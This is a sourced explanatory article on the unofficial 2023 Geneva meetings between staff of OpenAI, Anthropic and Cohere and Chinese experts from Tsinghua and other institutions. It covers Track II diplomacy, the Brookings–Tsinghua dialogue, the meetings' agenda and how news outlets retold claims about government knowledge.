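# The 2023 Geneva talks between Western AI companies and Chinese AI experts

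## Unofficial diplomacy on AI before July 2023

On 11 January 2024 the *Financial Times* reported that staff of three Western AI companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere, had met Chinese scientists and policy experts in Geneva in July and October 2023. The Indian news site Firstpost, summarizing the report in *US-based AI companies like OpenAI, Anthropic have been secretly engaging* (2024), said that a private mediation firm, the Shaikh Group, had arranged the meetings. The news drew attention because Washington was blocking sales of advanced chips to China, and Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies* described the talks as a rare sign of cooperation between two powers competing for technological supremacy.

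The Geneva meetings were unofficial diplomacy, an old practice that American and Chinese experts had already been applying to AI for almost four years.

### Track I, Track 1.5 and Track II

Specialists sort diplomacy into tracks by who takes part. Track I means official talks between governments, whose delegates can negotiate on behalf of their states. In Track 1.5, officials join non-government experts but attend in a private capacity, so what they say does not count as their government's position. Track II talks take place without officials, among scholars, retired officers, former diplomats and sometimes company staff. These participants often have their governments' knowledge but cannot make commitments on anyone's behalf. The American diplomat Joseph Montville coined the term "Track Two" in 1981, though the practice is older.

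*A Primer on Multi-track Diplomacy*, by staff of the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), explains why people use unofficial diplomacy. Officials in a Track 1.5 meeting can put their government's talking points aside and try out ideas without worrying that the press will report them. Track II participants usually know their government's position but have no duty to defend it, and the same people can keep meeting for years as official relations improve or worsen. The usual example of success is the 1993 Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization, which began as Track II talks and ended as Track I. But Johnny Walsh, one of the USIP contributors, warned that such talks almost always reach a point where governments have to take over. He also thought some of the apparent growth of Track II was relabelling, because academic exchanges that always took place now often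 go by that name.

The boundaries are blurred in practice, since a Track II participant can be very close to the state without working for it. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) expected this to be more true of Chinese participants than American ones in their guide for organisers, *International AI safety dialogues*, because Beijing probably has more control over its universities and companies than Washington has over its own. This limits what Chinese participants can say and affects how others interpret it. Soviet scientists were in a similar position at the Pugwash conferences, the Cold War meetings on nuclear weapons. People from Tsinghua University in Beijing, a state-backed institution, took part in the Geneva meetings.

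People often call unofficial diplomacy "back-channel" diplomacy, as the USIP primer does, but a writer in the magazine Canadian Government Executive argues that Track II and back channels are different. In the strict sense, a back channel is a secret line between governments, carried by people acting on instructions, which Track II delegates don't have. A private meeting of company staff in a Swiss city can easily be mistaken for a back channel.

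### How a Track II dialogue works

The convener, which can be a think tank, a university or a mediation firm, invites the parties, hosts them, sets the rules and finds the money. According to the Canadian article, a convener must refuse any funder who sets conditions and must disclose who is paying, because one that acts as somebody's agent soon becomes known for it and cannot continue.

Guest and colleagues recommended holding such talks somewhere easy to reach and roughly neutral, such as Switzerland or Singapore, which both have fairly good relations with Washington and Beijing. Neutral ground is only a preference, though. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025) came out of a Track II dialogue on the digital economy that met in Beijing.

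Unofficial dialogues commonly use the Chatham House rule, under which participants may use what they heard but may not reveal who said it. Guest and colleagues thought organisers should also consider keeping the guest list confidential, because some people will only come, or only speak freely, if it is. A confidential list makes the talks less credible, so they suggested publishing some of the names as a compromise.

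AI companies have another reason to want strict rules for such talks. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) described how the talks could do unintended damage. Some safety techniques also make a system more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, makes the model easier to steer, which helps a rival's products as much as it helps safety. An engineer who explains the finer points at a safety meeting may be handing over know-how. Participants can also reveal how capable their employer's unreleased systems are by talking about which research the company is funding. Guest and Williams wanted organisers to address these risks by choosing suitable subjects, such as lessons from testing models before release or which risks need international rules.

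Participants in unofficial talks then have to pass what they learn to people with power. The USIP staff call the ways of doing this "transfer" mechanisms. Confidential briefings and memos reach officials, while speeches and op-eds reach everyone else. Sometimes officials give participants questions to explore. The Wire China reported that in early November 2023, half a dozen of America's most senior retired officers met Chinese counterparts in Beijing with a question from Pentagon and White House officials. The meeting took place a week before President Joe Biden was due to see President Xi Jinping.

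Dialogues like these publish a text only at the end, if at all. Guest and colleagues saw a good argument for publishing one, because if American and Chinese experts are both on record as worried about the same danger, it becomes harder for either side to neglect safety on the theory that the other will neglect it anyway. The National Committee's digital-economy dialogue publishes agreed recommendations even though its sessions are off the record and include people from industry.

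### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

One of the earliest Track II dialogues on AI is between the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). It covers AI in national security, chiefly weapons. In a webinar transcribed in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations Between the United States* (2025), CISS deputy director Xiao Qian recalled how it began. In July 2019, CISS held a special session on AI at a forum it was hosting. Brookings then approached the centre's head, former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, about a dialogue between the two countries, and the first round took place that October. Xiao and Zhu (2024), in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*, name Fu and the retired American general John Allen as the founders.

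Chris Meserole, who helped set up the dialogue at Brookings, told the same webinar that the worry was an arms race in which each side builds because the other is building and neither can ask what the other intends. He and his colleagues deliberately started with two countries because, in their reading of the history, norms on nuclear weapons had begun between the superpowers and then spread to other countries.

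The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, a charity founded by the Australian businessman Andrew Forrest, paid for the work, according to Ryan Hass and Colin Kahl in Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. The teams met in neutral countries and moved online during the pandemic. Xiao and Zhu say they kept to two rounds a year even when US-China relations were at their lowest. They had held nine rounds by February 2024, and Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) count 14 by June 2026 in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*.

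According to Meserole, the American and Chinese participants came to trust each other through ordinary steps. They agreed at the start to keep the talks private, published nothing for the first few years, and had dinners together. They also wrote memos before the early rounds, and he rated most highly those that set out how each side thought AI systems could fail. He reasoned that if American planners believe their Chinese counterparts don't understand how unreliable the technology is, they will expect China to rush it into service and will feel pressure to cut corners themselves, and the same holds in reverse. A memo showing that the other side does understand removes that reason for cutting corners.

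Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs war games at Stanford's Hoover Institution, designed the scenario exercises. She began with short hypotheticals, such as an AI-enabled conventional weapon going off by accident or AI playing a part in a nuclear crisis, to move participants away from their prepared remarks. Later, when the teams could meet in person, she put Americans and Chinese on the same side of the table. She wrote the cases so that nobody could tell which country had made the mistake, which kept the players focused on the accident rather than blame. The two sides also took turns proposing scenarios, which she found informative because the choices showed what each side feared most.

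The glossary shows how slow and modest the results can be. The teams had found that they lacked shared meanings for basic words, so they set up a working group on terminology. By February 2023, according to Tsinghua CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024), the Chinese experts had proposed 64 terms and the Americans 42, and 25 had reached "joint interpretation". Xiao and Zhu call this consensus on 25 terms. Hass and Kahl, more guardedly, wrote that for the first six terms, including "lethality" and "autonomous weapons systems", the teams compared definitions that agencies of the two governments had already published and did not look for a shared one. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), released that August, is a pair of parallel glossaries, one from each team. Agreement on the 25 terms therefore probably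 means that each side had explained its meaning to the other's satisfaction, which is useful but much less than 25 common definitions. The teams still differed over how to tell autonomy from intelligence.

Both institutions kept their governments informed. Xiao and Zhu mention that the two think tanks sent summary reports to government departments and invited official observers. Under the USIP definition, government observers would move the dialogue some way towards Track 1.5, though everyone involved calls it Track II.

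The dialogue's influence is hard to judge from outside. The teams agreed that humans must keep the final decision to use nuclear weapons, and in November 2024 Biden and Xi endorsed the same principle in Lima. Kahl, who heads the American delegation, said in the webinar that he was proud of that. But in the sources used here, only people who ran the dialogue connect the two events, and the two nuclear powers had reason enough to reach that principle without help.

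The dialogue also had no named Chinese participants representing AI companies, a gap the Geneva meetings partly filled. The interim report from Tsinghua lists 17 Chinese team members, all from universities and research institutes, including two retired senior colonels. It adds that a few important others prefer to stay unnamed.

### Washington, Beijing and the AI companies in mid-2023

Xiao Qian told the webinar that the more sanctions came out, the harder it was to hold the dialogue. The important ones for AI dated from October 2022, when the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell China the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. American officials called their approach "small yard, high fence", meaning tight restrictions on a small set of technologies. In *Getting Along in the Complex World of AI* (2024), the Tsinghua researchers Sun and Liu saw little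 prospect of change in the short term.

Chinese and American researchers had meanwhile often worked together on AI. *AI entanglements*, a study by MERICS, a Berlin institute that specialises in China, cites a database that lists 64,325 AI publications co-written by Chinese and American authors between 2010 and 2021. That was nearly three times the figure for the next pair, the United States and Britain.

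In July 2023, the US and Chinese governments had not yet held talks on AI, so any meeting between Americans and Chinese specifically about AI had to be unofficial. Biden and Xi endorsed government talks only in November 2023, and the first round took place in May 2024, also in Geneva but separate from the company meetings. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) called it the two countries' first official bilateral dialogue on the subject.

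The three companies that went to Geneva differed in size and prominence. OpenAI, in San Francisco, had brought AI to wide public attention with its chatbot ChatGPT, released in November 2022. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, made a rival chatbot, Claude, and was well funded. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, tech giants join White House initiative to address AI risks* (2023) reported that Anthropic and another startup, Inflection, had recently raised more than $1.7 billion between them. Cohere was a smaller company from Toronto that sold language models to businesses.

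On 10 June 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a conference in Beijing by video link that China should play a key part in setting safety rules for powerful AI, according to the Bloomberg story in Caixin, *OpenAI’s CEO Calls on China to Help Shape AI Safety Guidelines* (2023). Inquirer Technology's *OpenAI CEO Asks China For AI Rule Making* quotes him as saying that China has "some of the best AI talents in the world" and that alignment, the problem of making an AI system act on the intentions or values it is meant to follow, needs the best minds from everywhere. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which has the support of China's science ministry and the city government, hosted him. Guest and colleagues count the academy among the leading developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, so Altman was asking competitors for help. ETCentric's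 *Altman Calls on China to Participate in Global AI Rulemaking* reports that representatives of Anthropic and Nvidia, the American firm whose best chips the export controls kept out of China, also spoke at the conference.

On 21 July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) accepted the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). They agreed to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, and to protect their unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it. They also agreed to develop ways to mark AI-generated content, such as watermarks, to report publicly on what their systems could and could not do, and to share information on managing AI risks with one another and with governments, civil society and academia.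 The document does not specify which countries' governments or academics, and it neither encouraged nor prohibited safety talks with Chinese experts. The White House had consulted 20 other countries about the commitments, including Kenya, Brazil, Japan and the United Kingdom, but not China.

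## The two Geneva meetings: who took part and what was discussed

The first Geneva meeting took place in July 2023, the same month as the White House commitments, and the second that October. The public learned of them only in January 2024, from Madhumita Murgia's article in the *Financial Times*. The article is behind a paywall, so most people read about the meetings in other outlets that retold the story. These retellings agree on the main facts, but a claim that appears in only one of them is usually a misreporting of the original.

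Cohen (2024), in *U.S. Firms Worked Covertly with Chinese Experts to Brainstorm AI Policy*, was the most careful to specify who told the newspaper what. His article for the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative American news service, adds no reporting of its own because the companies, Tsinghua and the mediators did not immediately answer his questions.

Only one person, Salman Shaikh, whose firm convened the meetings, has spoken about them under his own name. Several unnamed people say they took place. An unnamed "negotiator" who attended told the newspaper that governments knew beforehand, and a negotiator, perhaps the same one, told it that more sessions would follow. The retellings attribute other claims, including the supposed effect on the United Nations and the UK summit, to the newspaper itself and not to any speaker. The word "negotiator" is odd for Track II, where nobody has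 the authority to negotiate for a government. The person may have worked for the convener, but that is a guess.

The retellings also give a single list of participants and a single agenda for both meetings, so outsiders cannot tell whether all three companies attended both or what changed between July and October.

### Participants

The Western side consisted of scientists and policy experts from the three companies. Il Sole 24 Ore attributes the disclosure to several people with knowledge of the facts, which is better than one anonymous source, but no individual is identified and there is no headcount or list of job titles. Without job titles, it is harder to judge how serious the meetings were, because a policy adviser can explain a company's public position, while a senior researcher can explain how the company tests its models and perhaps change those tests.

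Cohere is Canadian, although most retellings treat all three companies as American. DailyAI describes them as "representing the US", but no account suggests that any of them represented a government.

The Chinese participants came from Tsinghua University and other state-backed institutions that nobody has named. The affiliation alone doesn't show whether the Tsinghua participants were policy or technical experts. The university's Center for International Security and Strategy, Brookings's partner, works on foreign and security policy. Its Institute for AI Industry Research works on the technology itself, and the institute's founding dean, Ya-Qin Zhang, helped convene a separate dialogue between Chinese and Western scientists in October 2023, according to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). The AI developer Zhipu also grew out of a Tsinghua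 laboratory. People from the center would have discussed international rules, while people from the institute or Zhipu could have discussed how engineers train and test models.

No account places the security centre, CISS, at the Geneva talks, though its four years of talks with Brookings make it a plausible participant. No list of the Geneva participants is public, whereas CISS published the participants' names when it discussed AI with HD, another mediation organisation, shortly after the UK summit.

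Some retellings contain errors. *Secret talks among US companies and Chinese experts on AI safety*, in the newsletter Ben's Bites, dates the meetings to 2022 and describes the Chinese participants as government experts. The second error matters because the participation of serving officials would have made the talks Track 1.5 or even Track I. IndraStra's *Secret Diplomacy Unveiled* (2024), which carries a notice that software generated it from a news feed, places Tsinghua among the "North American AI groups" in one sentence. One aggregator's headline names Inflection instead of Anthropic, but none of the fuller accounts places Inflection in Geneva. The most likely explanation is a mix-up between two young companies that had signed the same White House commitments and raised large sums at about the same time, though nobody has confirmed this.

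### The companies that were not there

ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not take part, according to Firstpost and The Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'*. DailyAI cites insiders for this. ByteDance owns TikTok, Tencent runs the messaging service WeChat, and Baidu runs China's best-known search engine, so these were the firms most able to bring AI to hundreds of millions of Chinese users. It is unknown whether they declined an invitation or never received one.

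Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was briefed on the talks but did not attend. Nobody has reported who briefed it.

The participants were therefore unevenly matched, with companies on one side and universities and institutes on the other. One participant told the *Financial Times* that nobody could set international standards on AI safety and alignment without agreement between "this set of actors", and that their agreement would make it much easier to bring others along. The claim is reasonable if the speaker meant the United States and China, as The Asia Business Daily took it, but too strong if it referred to the people in the room. The Chinese firms that would have to apply a standard were absent, as was one of the leading Western laboratories.

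One advantage of including academics is that a Tsinghua professor may be able to get a good idea from Geneva into a Chinese AI standard, perhaps more directly than an American professor could at home. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) observed in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* that various Chinese AI standards list authors from universities, industry and government together. But no account reports that anyone took an idea from the talks into a standard.

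The lopsidedness also meant that any accidental disclosure of the kind Guest and Williams worried about would have gone mainly from the Western side to the Chinese side, because company staff know things about unreleased systems that university researchers usually don't. The Western companies had no chance to ask ByteDance or Baidu how they tested a chatbot before release.

### The Shaikh Group

The Shaikh Group, the firm that brought these people together, had a background in conflict mediation rather than AI. Bradford Literature Festival's *Salman Shaikh*, a short biography of the founder, describes it as a peace-building organisation that works on violent conflict, mainly in the Middle East and North Africa. Shaikh has led mediation and Track II talks on Syria, the wider Levant, the Gulf and Iran. Before founding the group, he directed the Brookings Institution's Doha Center and held several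 posts at the United Nations. The UN posts listed by Normandie pour la Paix, a French peace forum, include political adviser to the Secretary-General's personal representative for Lebanon during the 2006 war and a post with the UN's coordinator for the Middle East peace process.

Shaikh's work at Brookings concerned conflict and politics in the Middle East. Brookings was already running an AI dialogue with Tsinghua, but no account links it to the Geneva talks.

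A mediator from another field has some advantages. He has no product to sell and no published opinion on whether advanced AI might wipe out humanity, and he knows how to keep people talking when their governments are at odds. But he can't easily tell when an engineer has given away something valuable, or when two experts are using one word for different things. Even with AI specialists on both teams, Brookings and Tsinghua needed a working group on terminology to deal with the second problem.

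Shaikh told the *Financial Times* that his group saw an opportunity to bring together "key US and Chinese actors working on AI". He said its main aim was to underscore the vulnerabilities, risks and opportunities that come with the wide deployment of AI models around the world. This is the strongest evidence available because the convener confirmed the talks on the record. But Shaikh described raising awareness of risks in AI products already in wide use, and his statement, as Cohen quotes it, does not list the companies or mention an agreement. The unnamed participants went further, saying that the ultimate goal was to find a scientific path to the safe development of more sophisticated AI.

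None of the accounts mentions a funder, so it is unknown who paid for the talks. If the companies covered the costs, the Chinese participants were guests of the firms whose conduct was under discussion. Government funding would have brought the talks closer to official diplomacy. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue shows that a convener can disclose its funders without harming the talks, since Brookings has named the two philanthropies that paid for its side's work.

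### The agenda

According to nearly every account, the participants met because they were concerned that powerful AI could spread misinformation and damage social cohesion. Participants told the newspaper that they also discussed the risks of AI more generally and wanted to encourage investment in safety research. The experts explored ways to cooperate technically and worked on policy proposals, none of which has been published.

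Rivals have reason to discuss investment in safety research. A company that moves researchers and computing power from new products to safety may fall behind a competitor that doesn't. That risk looks smaller if each side hears that the other is investing too. But the Tsinghua participants could not speak for Baidu about its spending, so the Western staff would have learned, at best, more about what Chinese universities were doing.

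The negotiator said that, after the progress so far, later sessions would focus on scientific and technical proposals for aligning AI systems with the laws and cultural norms of each society. Firstpost dropped the word "each", which makes the plan sound like a search for common values. Cohen kept it, and under that wording the two sides could work on methods without trying to reconcile their values.

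In rough outline, a developer writes a rulebook for its chatbot, hires people to compare the chatbot's answers against it, and trains the model towards the answers they prefer. With a different rulebook and different graders, the same procedure produces a chatbot that behaves differently. If a user asks for help placing a bet, the rulebook might allow an answer with a warning where gambling is legal, but in China, where most gambling is a crime, it would call for a refusal. Experts from both countries could compare notes on the procedure, such as how to write rules that graders apply consistently or how to check whether the model still follows them when users try to trick it, without discussing whether gambling is wrong.

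They could also build shared tests for gaps in a model's knowledge of other cultures. According to Siddiqui and colleagues, the Chinese company Baichuan has acknowledged that its models may not fully account for biases relevant outside China. A model trained in California could well have the opposite blind spot. Companies in both countries want to sell abroad, so they also have a commercial reason to care about this.

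The formula has a serious drawback. Chinese rules on AI-generated content cover politics as well as gambling, so better methods for making a model follow rules also make it better at avoiding subjects the government dislikes. An American researcher could reasonably refuse to help with that. A supporter of the talks could reply that Chinese developers will make their models follow Chinese law anyway, and that a model that reliably follows rules is safer for everyone. That is a fair point, but a weaker one if the help makes censorship easier or more thorough.

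Respecting each society's norms works for harms that stay inside that society, but it offers little guidance on a model that helps someone make a pathogen or one that escapes its operators' control. Those dangers would cross borders, so the two countries would need at least some identical rules. Nothing in the accounts indicates whether the planned sessions took place or would have covered such cases.

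### Did the two sides have common ground on these subjects?

Siddiqui and colleagues, including researchers at Oxford, Stanford and the Centre for the Governance of AI, collected 44 Chinese and American documents in April 2024. These included laws, standards, company white papers and companies' technical reports on new models. Researchers fluent in both languages read the originals line by line and sorted 430 quotations by type of risk and type of governance measure. They then graded how much the Chinese and American material overlapped for each type. "Strong" meant that nearly all the material agreed, "moderate" meant partial agreement with important differences, and "weak" meant that most of the evidence pointed to different understandings.

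The two kinds of risk that came out as strong were users not knowing enough about the systems they deal with and systems not working reliably. Two kinds of measure also came out as strong, using AI to improve safety and bringing government, companies and academics together. Most of the rest was moderate. Privacy was weak, as were several measures that regulators would need, including liability for harm and disclosure of information about AI systems.

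None of the categories matches the Geneva agenda exactly, so the comparison takes some interpretation. The two countries had similar remedies for misinformation. American companies had pledged to develop labels for AI-generated content, and Chinese laws and draft laws asked providers to add hidden identifiers that would make its source traceable. The countries differed more on the danger itself. When the researchers collected their documents, OpenAI's internal safety framework treated a model's ability to persuade people as a hazard to measure. The researchers found limited recognition of this hazard in China, where regulators had instead worried for years about algorithms that can shape public opinion or mobilise the public. The experts in Geneva could therefore agree on "social cohesion" while the Western experts thought mainly of voters misled by a machine and the Chinese experts of crowds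 the state can't manage.

Technical cooperation faces a similar difficulty. Documents from both countries call for testing models before and after release, but for different things. American evaluators want to know whether a model makes it easier to build a biological weapon, for example, than an internet search would. The closest Chinese equivalent at the time, a benchmark from a state-linked institute, asked about hazardous chemicals and classed them as content that violates laws and regulations, alongside gambling and pornography. A Chinese model could pass by refusing to discuss a chemical, but an American evaluator would still want to find out what the model knows and whether a determined user could extract it. Before running joint tests, the two sides would have to agree on which of these to test for.

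Policy proposals on registration would have run into the same problem. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained on biological sequence data. Chinese providers had to file their algorithms with the internet regulator if their services could mobilise society. Both are forms of registration, which explains the grade of "moderate", but a single rule for both countries would have to be based on the computing used in training, the service's potential effect on the public, or both.

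The study has no category for research spending, the remaining item from Geneva. The closest is using AI for safety, where there was strong agreement. Siddiqui and colleagues thought that subject would suit Track II meetings of scientists. They suggested leaving content labels to an industry coalition that already works on them, and dangers to national security to governments.

The study has limits as a test of the Geneva agenda. Most of the documents date from 2023 or later, so some postdate the meetings. The American half relies heavily on Biden's executive order, which Donald Trump has since rescinded, and its company documents came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind but not Cohere. The researchers resolved disagreements by discussion and did not calculate how often two readers would grade the same passage alike. They also warned that dialogue is not always most useful where there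 is common ground, which seems right because two countries that already agree on reliability may gain more from discussing weapons testing.

Of the 241 Chinese quotations in the collection, 115 come from its 13 Chinese company documents. One of these documents is a Tencent paper that describes measures against the theft of model weights, and another Tencent paper refers to the model evaluations that American companies were running. Tencent was one of the three firms missing from Geneva, and its staff could probably have said more about the practical side of the agenda than a university delegation could.

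### The claim that the talks influenced the UN and the UK summit

The most ambitious claim about the meetings is that they affected two public events, the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI in July 2023 and the UK's AI Safety Summit that November. Cohen wrote that the talks had an impact on the discussions "surrounding" the two events, a word broad enough to cover a single informal conversation between a participant and a diplomat. Firstpost wrote that the talks contributed to the discussions at the events, and DailyAI wrote only that they were "potentially feeding into" them. None of these accounts names a speaker.

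The Asia Business Daily reversed the claim, reporting that the people in Geneva had discussed policy proposals from the UN meeting and the UK summit. This is almost impossible for the summit, which took place after both Geneva meetings. The October participants could have talked about the Security Council's debate or about plans for the summit, but not about what the summit's delegates later said.

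The Security Council met on 18 July 2023, so the October meeting in Geneva came too late to affect it. The July meeting could have done so only if it took place earlier that month, and none of the accounts gives the day. Even then, the participants would have had at most two and a half weeks to turn a first conversation between strangers into something a diplomat could use.

Anthropic also reached the Council much more directly. Jack Clark, one of its founders, briefed the members in person that day, as did Zeng Yi, a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Any idea from Anthropic or Chinese researchers that came up in the debate could have come from these two briefings. The Council adopted no text, so only the speeches could show any influence.

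The UK summit is a more plausible case. Both Geneva meetings came before it, and its delegates agreed on a text. However, China's attendance was already being arranged. According to Matsakis (2023), in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, Britain had invited China despite some controversy, and by 20 October Chinese officials were expected to attend. When the summit ended, Henshall (2023), in *AI Safety Summit Puts U.S.-China Relations in the Spotlight*, judged China's involvement significant but noted that questions remained about its cooperation with the United States.

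The United States and China both signed the summit's text, the Bletchley Declaration, along with Britain, the European Union and about two dozen other countries. Siddiqui and colleagues summarise the signatories' concerns as risks to human rights, privacy and fairness, plus possible catastrophic harm if people misuse AI or lose control of it. The signatories also mentioned disinformation and the difficulty of keeping advanced systems aligned with human intent, and they accepted that approaches may differ according to countries' circumstances and legal frameworks.

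Some of this resembles the Geneva agenda, and the last point resembles the plan to align systems with each society's laws, but this proves very little. Diplomats put clauses about national circumstances into many kinds of agreements, and misinformation and alignment were common topics by then. Altman had talked about alignment to a Beijing audience in June, before the first Geneva meeting.

None of the accounts offers specific evidence that the Geneva talks influenced the summit, such as a dated paper from the talks with an unusual proposal, like a particular threshold or testing procedure, that later appeared in a delegate's speech or a draft of the Declaration. Nor do they offer a public statement from an official who worked on the summit that a memo from the talks had changed the text, or a participant list showing that someone attended both. Without knowing any of the proposals made in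 Geneva, nobody can search the public records for them.

A weak form of the claim is easier to believe because Britain was behind both events. It held the rotating presidency of the Security Council in July 2023 and called the AI meeting, and it also hosted the summit. If the negotiator was right that British officials knew about Geneva, a briefing to one or two people in London could have informed both events. The briefing might have told them which subjects the Chinese experts were willing to discuss, which would have been useful to hosts who had just invited China but would not have shown in the Declaration.

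## What the American, British and Chinese governments knew

An unnamed negotiator said the organisers arranged the meetings with the knowledge of the White House and of British and Chinese officials. All other accounts of the governments' role trace back to this person.

Readers have tended to take more from the claim than it contains. A government can know about a private meeting without approving it, sponsoring it or being represented at it. If an official reads an email about a planned workshop and does nothing, the government knows about it. Approval requires a decision by someone with authority, even if only that the government has no objection. A sponsor pays for, hosts or requests the event, and usually gets a say in the agenda. A government is represented only if delegates attend on its instructions and speak for it.

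The negotiator said only that the governments knew about the talks, and nobody with first-hand information has reported that they approved them. Thin evidence suggests that the governments did not sponsor the talks. Shaikh described them as his own group's idea, though who paid for them is unknown, and none of the fuller accounts places a serving official in the room. When the American and Chinese governments met on AI in May 2024, the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) listed the departments on each side, including State and Commerce for the Americans and five ministries and agencies plus a Communist Party office for the Chinese. Nobody issued a comparable statement for the company meetings.

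### How the claim changed in retelling

Several outlets kept close to the negotiator's meaning. Cohen wrote that the White House "was aware of the planning of the meetings", and Ben's Bites wrote that officials of the three governments "knew about the organization" of them. Il Sole 24 Ore wrote that the meetings took place "after briefing" the officials. This wording is slightly stronger because it means somebody deliberately told the officials, but they still only received information.

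Firstpost wrote that the meetings "received support from the White House" and from British and Chinese officials. This is probably the most misleading change, because Firstpost still credited the statement to the negotiator. A reader would think that somebody who was in the room had described American backing, which could mean anything from informal encouragement to funding.

IndraStra added "approval" to the original "knowledge", writing that the talks had the "knowledge and approval" of the White House and of British and Chinese officials. Its staff did not edit the story, so probably nobody checked the addition. The Asia Business Daily reported, without giving a source, that the three governments were "all fully aware of this meeting in advance". The other accounts support "in advance", but "fully" has no basis and suggests that officials had seen the guest list and the agenda, and perhaps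 the proposals.

A hostile commentary in the Weekly Voice said the American and British governments were "reportedly informed" and did not mention Beijing. DailyAI omitted the claim. None of these outlets did its own reporting on the governments, so "support" and "approval" are rewordings that add no evidence.

### How far to trust one negotiator

The negotiator's role affects how much they could have known firsthand. A member of the convener's staff might have briefed all three governments and would know exactly what they had heard. A company researcher would know at most about their own employer's contacts and would have heard the rest secondhand. "The White House" could mean the national security adviser or a junior member of staff, and the accounts don't identify any British or Chinese ministry. It is also unclear from the accounts whether officials knew about both meetings from the start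 or learned of the talks only before the October one.

The negotiator may also have had a motive for saying that the governments knew. Guest and colleagues warned in a guide published on 31 October 2023 that officials might see participants in such talks as conducting foreign policy without authorisation, and that meeting people from a rival country could hurt someone's career. Saying that the governments knew all along would be an obvious defence against both complaints. The claim may still be true, but this possible motive is a reason to want a second source.

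The best argument for believing the negotiator is that organisers of unofficial talks routinely tell governments about them. Guest and colleagues thought that organisers could not hide participants' identities from governments and should not try, even if they hid them from the public. DefenseScoop reported that before a Track II meeting in Thailand in May 2024, the American team discussed its plans with Pentagon offices responsible for policy and emerging technology, and intended to return afterwards to discuss the results. One participant described a looser method, in which retired officials "debrief over a beer" with their old colleagues.

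A former senior American official involved in the same talks assumed that every meeting included somebody whose job was to collect information on the Americans. The official didn't mind, because a report sent through Chinese intelligence would get the message to Beijing faster.

If the Geneva meetings worked at all like this, it would be odd for the governments not to know about them. OpenAI and Anthropic could also easily have mentioned the talks in Washington when they accepted the White House's voluntary commitments in July 2023, though nobody has reported that they did. The claim that the governments knew is therefore quite likely true, but how much officials knew is unknown.

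### What the governments said in public

The White House declined to comment on the negotiator's claim, according to IndraStra. This tells us little, because press offices often refuse to discuss private meetings whether or not they know about them. Cohen also sent questions to the White House and had no answer when he published, but that tells us even less because he was writing the day after the story broke. None of the retellings includes a response from the British government.

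The Chinese embassy in London did respond. DailyAI quotes it as saying that China supports "efforts to discuss AI governance" and to develop frameworks, norms and standards "based on broad consensus". The quoted sentence does not mention Geneva, Tsinghua, the Shaikh Group or any of the companies.

When asked about the two meetings, the Chinese embassy gave a reply that was close to a stock phrase. On 18 October 2023, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson had expressed support for developing "AI governance frameworks, norms and standards based on broad consensus" and said China was ready for exchanges and practical cooperation with all sides (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative*, 2023). Firstpost's paraphrase of the embassy's reply also includes support for cooperation, so the embassy may well have reused both lines. The embassy was restating a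 general policy that was three months old, and it could have given the same answer if Beijing had approved the talks, if an official had merely heard of them, or if the press officer knew nothing about them.

### Why officials might want to know without being responsible

R. David Edelman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has worked in the US government and has years of experience in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast recorded at a UN conference in the city, he described Track II as a place to explore ideas while governments keep "total deniability in the outcomes". He said such talks also help officials, who have no time to hold hundred-hour dialogues or write fifty-page studies on every question and so rely on outside experts to look for new directions. He compared this to a UN group of cybersecurity experts in which he had taken part.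 The group tried to reach common understandings, and governments could then take up some of them or walk away.

If the experts in Geneva had proposed a joint test for dangerous models, an official in Washington could have read the proposal, noted which parts the Chinese participants disliked, and quietly dropped the idea. If the State Department had proposed it, dropping it would have meant withdrawing an American offer, and members of Congress would have asked why the department had made it.

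The deniability Edelman described covers the outcomes of the talks, not knowledge of them. An official who has been briefed can honestly say that the proposals were not the government's, but not that the government had never heard of the talks. Declining to comment avoids both statements.

The drawback of deniability is that the other side can't tell whether anyone with power is behind an idea. Scott Kennedy, a China specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told NPR in *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) that Track II talks need some government support on both sides to work. If he is right, and Washington and Beijing knew about the Geneva talks but didn't support them, the participants probably had little chance of changing policy.

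Governments sometimes use Track II dialogues to float ideas as well as to listen. Sarah Beran, formerly the top China official on President Biden's National Security Council, told NPR that officials did this when they were trying to revive military talks with China, which had stopped after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022. They floated ideas about the level and subjects of renewed talks, then returned to official channels to negotiate. In November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed to resume the military talks.

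So the Biden White House was willing to put its own ideas into unofficial talks around the time of the Geneva meetings. That would have been a much closer relationship than the one the negotiator described, but Beran was talking about military communications, and nothing suggests that officials did the same in Geneva. No one who was then an American, British or Chinese official is known to have made a statement about the 2023 company meetings.

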